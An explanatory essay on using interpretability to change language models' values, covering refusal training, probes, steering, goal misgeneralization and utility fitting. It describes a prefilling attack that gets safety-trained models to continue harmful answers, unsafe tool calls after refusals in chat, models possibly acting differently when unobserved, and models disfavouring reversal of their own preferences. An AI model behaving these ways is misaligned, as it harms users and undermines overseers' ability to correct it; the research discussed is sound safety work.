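# Using interpretability to change what a language model values, not only what it refuses

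## Refusal training, internal representations and the basic tools

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Developers who turn these networks into assistants want them to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a fraud, and most safety training teaches them to do so. A smaller line of research tries to change a model's values using interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally to produce its output. Researchers look for the internal patterns behind a model's preferences and character, change those patterns, and examine the model's internals to check whether the change worked. A value here is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting, which shapes choices across many situations. A model can have values in this sense whether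 or not it has feelings.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training has two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (its billions of internal numerical settings) to make it slightly better at predicting the next token of ordinary text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. They trained the base version on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of material rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

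Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, this took about nine days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the network learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Preference optimisation comes next. Each prompt has two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and the common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The scorer may be a second network trained to predict human preferences, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Olmo 3 uses a variant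 with "verifiable rewards", which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing that second network with a fixed rule-based check.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developers judge harmful. Its examples are mixed into the data for the stages above, often as a small share, rather than forming a separate stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3's data, the safety set CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of 150,000 preference pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes how such pairs are made. The model answers each harmful prompt several times, and if its answers include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe completion the rejected one. The same data also includes benign prompts.

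Training has a large effect on behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark at each stage of training, and had another model judge whether its final answers gave substantive help. The base model gave such help in 39.0% of cases, and the model after SFT in 3.0%. The figure rose after DPO and was 3.9% at the end of RL, so the whole improvement came from SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

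### How thin is the addition?

Critics of refusal as the main safeguard doubt that such a drop reflects much change inside the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) writes that RLHF acts "more as a behavioral filter than fundamental value learning". Naseem bases this on earlier work that found changes mainly in the components that start a response and set its style, while the circuits for knowledge and reasoning changed little. The paper is a survey and doesn't test this claim experimentally, so the quotation is best read as a statement of the critics' view rather than new evidence for it.

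Much of the evidence for that view dates to 2024, when Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models with their base versions. They ran each pair over the same harmful answers and measured how far the next-token probabilities diverged at each token. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. They then tested the base model Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Refusals are a common pattern in ordinary text, and a model that has learned to continue text will continue that pattern.

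A line of arithmetic shows why training can stop there. Write x for the request, h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token. Then

P(h given x) = P(h₁ given x) × P(the rest of h given x and h₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making harmful openings unlikely, without changing how likely the model is to continue from one. The usual training stages don't correct this. People who write example dialogues don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, and in RL a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the scorer to penalise. This matters when something other than the model supplies the opening. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The figure dropped to 2.8% after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model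 further on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 artificial examples in which a harmful opening breaks off into a refusal.

Later work has explained the shortcut and found ways around it, which suggests that shallowness in Qi's sense is a property of particular training recipes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the shortcut to the training objective, since early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive the strongest corrections under SFT, RLHF and DPO alike. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages and raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on its own measure. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation, and the effect of training spreads over that assessment and peaks near the decision. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem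 (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models by three methods each and found that fine-tuning on reasoned explanations made refusal less concentrated than plain SFT did.

Refusal may be thin in a second sense, since several studies have traced much of it in chat models to a compact internal signal that is partly separate from the encoding of harmfulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that a localised refusal mechanism shows only that some refusal behaviour is modular, not that all of a model's safety is one small part added at the end. Even a refusal that holds at every token position could be a response only to the type of request.

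### Two models that both decline

Suppose a man asks two language models for a phone script that will persuade a pensioner to move her savings into his account. Both refuse, perhaps in identical words. One refuses because the request matches a forbidden category, fraud, while the other treats the pensioner's loss as a reason not to help. A benchmark of harmful requests would give both models the same score.

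The two models would respond differently to a request that only looks like fraud, such as a bank asking for a sample scam call to teach its staff to recognise one. The type-matching model would decline again, while the model that gives weight to victims could help because there is no victim. Something like type-matching does occur in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of ordinary and safety data, its refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. The same model still complied with 47.8% of a set of disguised harmful requests. It had become much more sensitive to how a request sounds but only slightly better at detecting disguised harm. This outcome is not inevitable. Another of their models, Gemma-2-9B, refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts when the training data included reasoned explanations, though Llama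 trained in the same way still refused 42.8%.

What a model refuses and what it values might also differ when the harm is an action. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, some as plain chat and some with software tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. (The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because that model seldom called a tool at all. Every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.) A model that gave weight to the victim's interests would have the same reason to hold back in both settings. However, the tool versions named the tools explicitly, so the wording differed as well as the setting. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes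 models that decline in words after they have already issued the call. A small pilot in that paper trained models on 80 written refusals and 80 benign examples. In some models the refusals carried over to tool calls, but two others stopped using the tool even for benign requests.

The two models differ most when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Suppose each works overnight merging duplicate records in an electricity company's billing system, and the files show that the company kept collecting payments from forty elderly customers after they had closed their accounts. The instructions don't mention these customers. Refusal training doesn't cover this case, because its examples all start from a request and here there is no request to refuse. The type-matching model merges the records and finishes, while the model that gives weight to the customers' loss interrupts the job to report it.

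One such report would not show which model it came from, because a learned rule about flagging billing errors would produce the same message. Telling the models apart requires either many varied situations or a way to examine what the network computes.

### Activations, directions and probes

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream, the main channel through the network, as a running sum. Each layer takes the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method.

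Take concern for the victim as the trait. Researchers run the model on many texts in which the trait is present and average the activations, which gives (3, 1, 0). The average over comparable texts without it is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference of means:

(3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 0).

Dividing (2, 0, 0) by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0, 0). A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept or trait varies. In this example, only the first number changes along that line, but in a real model thousands would.

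A new text produces the activation (2.5, 0.4, 1). Projecting it onto the direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products: 2.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 2.5. Texts with the trait average 3 on this scale and texts without it average 1, so the new text lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 3. The values 0.4 and 1 don't affect the result because they are multiplied by 0.

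A probe uses such a reading to classify a text as showing the trait or not. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled activations how much weight to give each number and where to draw the boundary. With the weights (1, 0, 0) and the boundary at 2, halfway between the averages, it classifies the new text as showing the trait. Learned weights may differ from the difference of means, because the probe may also use other numbers that happen to separate the examples.

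Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic on five real models. They subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the average on harmful ones, then projected the activations from other prompts onto the resulting direction. In four of the models, the projection was lower when tools were available. In all five, lower projections were associated with unsafe tool calls, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

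A probe can detect a trait accurately without isolating it, because its direction also picks up whatever else differs between the two sets of texts. If the texts with the trait are also more polite, the direction will include politeness. The blog Astral Codex Ten raises a related worry, that a concept may have several directions, one for each kind of context, and that a probe finds only those its examples covered. Results also depend on which token the activations are read from. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations separate harmful from harmless text far more clearly at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn than at the last token of the text.

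A network can also represent information that its answers do not depend on. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this in six open base models and their post-trained versions by asking whether negated statements were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. On another task, telling human from machine-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the probes separated the texts well. In both cases post-training mostly changed how the model reads out what it represents, which gives some support to the critics of thin post-training. But in the two models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage, the weight changes behind the worse German judgements were in the early layers, so post-training had not just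 added a filter at the end.

### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model runs. Nguyen and colleagues write this as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. With α = 1, the example activation becomes (3.5, 0.4, 1), which is past the average for texts with the trait. With α = −1.5, it becomes (1, 0.4, 1), which matches the average for texts without it. The remaining layers compute from the altered activation. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only while it is applied.

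In a real network, unlike the three-dimensional example, later layers mix all the numbers together, so a strong push can damage abilities unrelated to the trait. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal, its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at strength 5 and to zero at strength 10. Gemma-2-9B kept its score under the same kind of steering. The damage therefore depends on the model, and a steering result is hard to interpret without a test of general ability.

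Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a researcher to name the trait beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original from them. The list must be longer because a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, by giving them overlapping directions. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. If an autoencoder had learned five features for the toy model, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 1), it could rewrite (2.5, 0.4, 1) as 2.5 of the first plus 1 of the second, with the other three at zero. Someone then has to look at the texts that activate each feature and decide what it stands for.

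That last step has proved harder than early results suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to the label. For practical tasks like lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods, and linear probes remain in everyday use.

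## What would count as a value inside a network, and the proposals to edit one

To claim that an edit changed what a model values, researchers need an account of what a model's values are. Finding a direction that separates texts showing concern for a victim from texts without it is not enough to show that the model has this value, because the model might compute the direction without using it, or use it only to pick a sympathetic tone. At least three accounts are in use, and they differ on whether the network contains anything to edit.

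### Three accounts of a model's values

On the dispositional account, a model's values are a pattern in its choices. If a model protects vulnerable people in many different situations, even when this makes it worse at its assigned task, it values their welfare, whatever goes on inside it. People usually summarise such a pattern with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Some patterns can't be summarised this way. A participant in the forum discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Kansas, Kansas to Nigeria and Nigeria to New York, and so keeps travelling between them.

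Researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' choices, but even a perfect fit is only a compact description of those choices. Another participant in the discussion points out that changing an AI's utility function makes it safe only if the function is "a distinct component at the engineering level". If a value is just a pattern in the choices, researchers can't edit it directly. They can only alter whatever produces the choices, then check whether the pattern has changed.

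The training objective of predicting the next token isn't a good candidate for a language model's value on any of the three accounts, though several people in that discussion say it is plainly the model's utility function. The objective is a formula in the training code that determines how the weights change during training, and it has no further effect on what the model does once training stops.

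The representational account is more demanding because it defines a value as an internal representation that causes the model's choices. An example would be a direction in the activations that makes protective actions more likely when someone stands to lose something. If such a representation exists, a single edit to it should change every choice that depends on it. But the account may be false of a given model, because a regular pattern of choices could come from many unrelated habits.

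The character account attributes values to the characters a network can simulate, not to the network as a whole. A pretrained network can continue a text written by a nurse or by a swindler, who have different values. The forum discussion cites a post by janus, a pseudonymous writer, that calls the network a simulator and suggests that only the characters it simulates are agents with goals. In the persona selection model, a recent version of this idea, post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. An editor could change that character's traits or which character appears, but a prompt could still call up the swindler.

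These accounts can all be true of the same model, since a character's traits might be directions in the activations. But what would count as evidence that a value has changed depends on the account.

### The agent that ran past the coin

We can't tell from good outputs which value a system has learned. The clearest demonstration used a small game-playing network, not a language model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it.

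The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this failure, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but its goal doesn't, goal misgeneralization. The agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward wasn't at fault. But "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves in every training level, so no one could have distinguished the two goals by the agent's scores on those levels.

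Even a score that looks like partial success on the altered levels can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

"Go right" is a guess about what the agent learned, since "go to the tall wall" would also explain its behaviour. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

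This experiment also matters for the representational account. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given position. Across 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. They rose sharply near the end of the level and were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. An actor that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped there or come back. So a researcher who searched the system for its value would have found the critic's estimate, which engineers call the value, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the agent would do next.

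The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization is dispositional. It compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes through a level. One is that the agent pursues some goal R, and the other is that it follows a fixed routine d with no goal:

P_goal(τ) = sum over R of P(τ given R) × P(R)

P_routine(τ) = sum over d of P(τ given d) × P(d)

P(R) and P(d) are how plausible each goal and each routine was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward on the new levels and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation than under the routine explanation. The scores are negative logarithms, so lower means more probable. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location scored 14.1 on the goal explanation and 30 on the routine explanation. A policy that got stuck scored 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes intractable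 for larger environments, according to the paper, so nobody could apply it to a language model as it stands.

The remedy took little effort once the researchers knew what to vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels brought the agent's goal much closer to the intended one. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. The difficulty with a language model is knowing what to vary, because kindness to users coincides in the training data with politeness, with approval from graders and probably with much else that nobody has listed.

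An agent can also learn to pursue a means instead of the end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

### Four tests of a claimed value change

Suppose a laboratory reports that it has given a model concern for fraud victims. By the definition of a value, the change should carry over to situations that were absent from training. Testing the model in new situations isn't enough, because the coin agent also handled thousands of new levels as long as the coin stayed on the right. The test has to include cases where the intended value and its closest alternatives would lead to different actions, such as the bank's sample scam call or the overnight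 billing job. It also needs a baseline like the one that only moved right.

Researchers should also be able to identify which internal representation produces the new choices, and altering that representation should alter those choices. This requirement rules out errors such as mistaking the critic's estimate for the actor's goal. A successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers have found the cause, because an edit can change an answer without touching whatever normally produces it. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a 2023 essay, reports that Hase and colleagues found that the success of editing a fact in a language model doesn't depend on making the edit where the model stores the fact.

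The new choices should also persist when the model believes it is unobserved. In training, a model's outputs can always be scored, much as the coin was always on the right, so "protect the pensioner" and "protect the pensioner when somebody is checking" produce the same outputs. This ambiguity is harder to remove than the one in the coin experiment, because an experimenter can move a coin, but any test of a model involves observing it. The experimenter has to make the model believe that nobody is watching, or interfere with its internal representation of being tested. On the character account, the model may play one character for examiners and another for everyone else.

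Finally, the change should survive further ordinary training, such as a later round on mathematics or tool use, since a value is a lasting disposition. Steering fails this test because it leaves the weights unchanged, though a steering experiment can still help to identify a cause. Requiring the change to survive attempts to remove the value would be far stricter, and perhaps undesirable, since developers who instil the wrong value will want to remove it.

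A bad value could pass all four tests, because they concern only whether a disposition is real and where it comes from. The coin agent's habit of running right, for example, was a real disposition.

### Expression and reliance

Testing for an internal cause requires separating what a model represents from what its decisions depend on. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expression, which is how far a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations, from reliance, which is how far a decision depends on the concept, whether or not the model represents it. A program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't change if only the gender changes. For harmful requests, the requirement is almost the reverse. The model has to rely on recognising the harm to refuse, and it should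 keep harmful content out of its answer.

An outside reader can often judge expression from the text, but not reliance. They can see that the résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. To test reliance, Fel and colleagues split the network at some layer into an encoder, which produces the activation, and a readout, which turns the activation into a score. They then change the concept's coordinate in the activation and check whether the score changes.

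The toy activation from the fraud example, (2.5, 0.4, 1), shows the arithmetic. Its first number, 2.5, is the reading for concern for the victim. Let the readout be a score for declining the request, and give the two models that both declined different readout weights. The model that matches types of request has the weights (0, 2, 1):

0 × 2.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1.8.

Setting the trait coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.4, 1), and the score is still 1.8. The model that gives weight to the victim has the weights (2, 0, 1):

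2 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 6.

Without the trait coordinate, the second model's score falls to 1. A probe would measure the same 2.5 in both models, so they express concern equally internally, but only the second relies on it. For a simple readout like this one, reliance is zero exactly when the dot product of the weights and the direction (1, 0, 0) is zero. The dot product is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

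How far to trust such a number depends on the replacement coordinate and the sign of the weight. Texts without the trait averaged 1 on this scale, so a coordinate of 0 is lower than the model would normally encounter. Fel and colleagues also describe a swap, which inserts the coordinate from another example. Inserting a coordinate of 1 lowers the second model's score from 6 to 3, a smaller and perhaps more realistic effect. A model with weights (−2, 0, 1) would rely just as heavily on concern for the victim, but that concern would make it less inclined to decline.

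The measurement depends on using the direction along which activations change when the concept changes, and a probe's weights may not follow that direction. If the concept also runs along a second direction, deleting only the first will understate how much the decision depends on the concept. Fel and colleagues caution that neither a lower penalty in training nor a detector that stops working proves that the unwanted behaviour has gone. In their experiments, some concepts moved to a new direction under pressure.

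### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes editing an AI's goal directly, an idea usually known by the paper's subtitle. He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which accepts any goal and looks for plans to achieve it. He also assumes that the AI will have formed an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. This second assumption rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning from the same world arrive at much the same concepts. Researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

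If this worked, it would remove what Wentworth calls the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, if an agent planned its route towards a stored target, engineers could replace "right-hand end" with "coin". Choosing a good target would be as hard as before. Wentworth adds that engineers would probably have to build the target from the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and repeat the rewiring throughout training. He expects "user intention" to be easier to express than "human values", and he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

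The main objection is that there may be no separable goal component to rewire. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argues that training favours computational efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of its behaviour depends on the habits that proposed those plans. Changing the goal it uses to choose among them would leave those habits unchanged. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised rules of thumb for winning. Someone could easily change its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, but its rules of thumb and endgame tables would be useless for that goal.

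Wentworth replies that search needn't be brute force and that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide to reaching any destination, even though it ignores the walls. Shah agrees that a network could be built this way but expects real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on. Neither offers measurements of a trained network. Wentworth also argues that a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous, but this is little help to anyone who wants to change the values of current language models.

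The concept could also fail. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a network may well contain concepts for the things people care about, but very fuzzy ones, which would give a search aimed at them a good deal of freedom in how to satisfy them. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly statement of strategy, still ends with retargeting the search. Its first stage is to resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that interpretability works reliably, so by his own account the tools for the first step of retargeting don't exist yet.

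### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner doubt that values take the form of a single goal. Their theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises, began as an account of people. It describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and that reward builds up gradually. When someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence a shard.

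The overview *Shard Theory* describes how shards grow. An infant has a simple circuit that makes it reach for a bright red disk in the middle of its view, because doing so once led to the taste of a lollipop. When crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to trigger the circuit, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. Over time, such circuits link up and respond to more kinds of situations. Since developers also train many AI systems by reward, similar shards might make up a network's values.

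The coin agent fits this theory fairly well. It moved right before every reward, so training strengthened moving right and never required the agent to represent the coin as a goal. For editing, the theory implies that researchers should look for several influences, use the reward history to work out which contexts activate each one, and strengthen or weaken them separately. That requires each influence to have its own identifiable circuitry, and the training history to be informative enough to predict which contexts will activate it.

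If values are spread over many circuits, any single edit is likely to be incomplete. Researchers might strengthen a model's concern for victims in conversations about fraud but leave unchanged the circuits that govern its behaviour in a billing job. Testing the model only on fraud conversations would then suggest that the edit had worked, so shard theory gives a specific reason to require that edits carry over to untrained situations. The theory is still too loose to define where one shard ends and the next begins, and a flexible enough list of shards could fit almost any behaviour after the fact. *Shard theory is it true for humans* adds that the theory leaves out top-down influences on how people learn values. If something comparable happens in a model that reasons at length, its reasoning could counteract an edit to the lower-level habits.

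### Intentional design

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, proposes to intervene earlier, while training is still forming the model's values. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Under intentional design, they would instead inspect what each training example would teach the model and decide which lessons to keep.

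McGrath's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate what the model would learn from a text into parts, Goodfire multiplies each sparse-autoencoder feature entry by entry with the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which training would push the activation. It then adds the products and multiplies the sum by how active the feature is. Suppose training would push the toy model's activation (2.5, 0.4, 1) by (0.4, 0, 0.1). The feature (1, 0, 0), with activity 2.5, gets 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The feature (0, 0.4, 1), with activity 1, gets 0.1. Most of what the model would learn from this example therefore concerns the first feature, and if that feature is labeled "pirate speech", a developer can try to keep the model from learning that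 part.

McGrath says deleting the pirate part from every gradient doesn't work because the data still reward pirate speech, so the network learns another way to represent it. His principle is "not to fight against gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts the weights. Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, follows this principle by using probe readings from a frozen copy of the model as rewards. In the longer run, McGrath imagines using a second language model to check every training example against a written constitution and determine what the first model should learn from it.

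The proposal requires dividing the network into parts with meanings that people can name, and those meanings must stay the same while training changes the rest of the network. It doesn't require a search process or values stored in one place. McGrath acknowledges that finding such stable parts is an unsolved problem. Meanings drift during training, many representations are curved and don't fit the straight directions that current tools are designed to find, and the techniques so far shape only fairly simple behaviour. He regards broad character traits such as helpfulness or caution as relatively easy to detect and shape, but the essay gives no measurements for this.

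A more basic doubt is whether such an edit changes the decision process or only the part of the network that matches a description. Pirate speech is only a way of talking, so removing its expression removes the whole problem. But training could strengthen a feature labeled "concern for victims", and make the model sound more caring, while the choice to send a wire transfer depends on something else. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives a related example about facts, in which developers overwrite everything a chatbot knows about where poisonous mushrooms grow. If the chatbot had harmful aims, it would still have them after the edit, and it could persuade users that foraging is safe or relearn the facts from a document that a user pastes in.

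McGrath judges interpretability tools by whether they can make training produce the desired results. That is a sensible measure for engineers, but the coin agent met it on every level that resembled its training. Internal checks could help, but Goodfire's method uses some of the same tools in training, and a tool that has shaped a model provides less independent evidence about it. McGrath suggests using less resource-intensive tools for training and reserving more intensive ones for testing. He concedes that this separation has a limit, because the most successful tools so far all rest on a shared assumption about how networks represent concepts, and they could all fail on a model that departed from it.

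## What tests of choices and self-reports show about a model's values

On the dispositional account, a model's values are a pattern in its choices, so researchers can look for them by offering the model many choices and checking whether its answers are consistent. A consistent pattern would also give them a baseline for measuring an edit's effects. If the answers change whenever someone rewords the question, the model may have no lasting disposition to edit.

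### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, using an algorithm that repeatedly selected outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

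The fit treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the kayak has mean 1.5 and a ten-dollar gift has mean 0.5, each with variance 0.5. The difference in means is 1, the square root is also 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts all the means and variances until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Comparisons left out of the fit then show how well a single set of numbers explains the model's choices.

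The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences like the traveller's became rarer, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases.

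So the answers probably come from a common source rather than hundreds of unrelated habits, but that source needn't be a value. A model that ranked outcomes by how good they would sound to a typical writer would also produce few cycles and a close fit. Even in the painting question, the model only has to name a choice, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

The rankings were stable under many changes of presentation. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still correlated strongly across versions. But the outcomes ranged from an asteroid strike to a free kayak, which made many comparisons easy, so a strong correlation over the whole set could hide substantial instability among outcomes with similar utilities.

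### Utility probes and a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They ran each model on one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from the activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the direct fit. The activations for a single outcome therefore contain enough information to rank it against others, as we would expect from the representational account. But a probe for how pleasant a text sounds might do nearly as well, and an accurate probe doesn't show that the choices rely on this information.

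They then tried to change the utilities by training, using a citizens' assembly as the target. Real assemblies bring together randomly selected members of the public to deliberate on a contested question. This one was a simulation, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played six citizens for each question. The profiles came from US census data, with a randomly assigned party, Democrat or Republican. If four of the six chose option A, the target probability p for A was 4/6. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to minimise

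−p × log P(A) − (1 − p) × log P(B),

which is lowest when the model's own probability for A equals p. A second term penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary instructions, to preserve its general abilities.

Before training, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions, and afterwards on 90.6%. A plot of its preferences on US policy proposals also showed less political bias. The model's choices clearly changed, but the 90.6% is weaker evidence of a changed value than it looks, because the training and test questions were about the same outcomes. The researchers made 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and then split the questions between training and testing. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could pass by learning a score for each one. In open questions, it picked the option with the highest utility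 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, so the new preferences guided its free answers slightly less than the old ones had, and neither guided them very much.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This bears on whether models would accept changes to their values, but the researchers note that it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

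### What happens when the answer options change

The most disputed finding concerns how models value human lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers describe such results as deeply ingrained biases.

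In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison with GPT-4o for the same 11 countries, but let the model answer on a scale. A ranking of countries appeared again when the scale had four points and no middle option. When they used five points, including "No preference", GPT-4o chose that neutral option for 100% of country pairs. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the format and don't reveal stable internal preferences.

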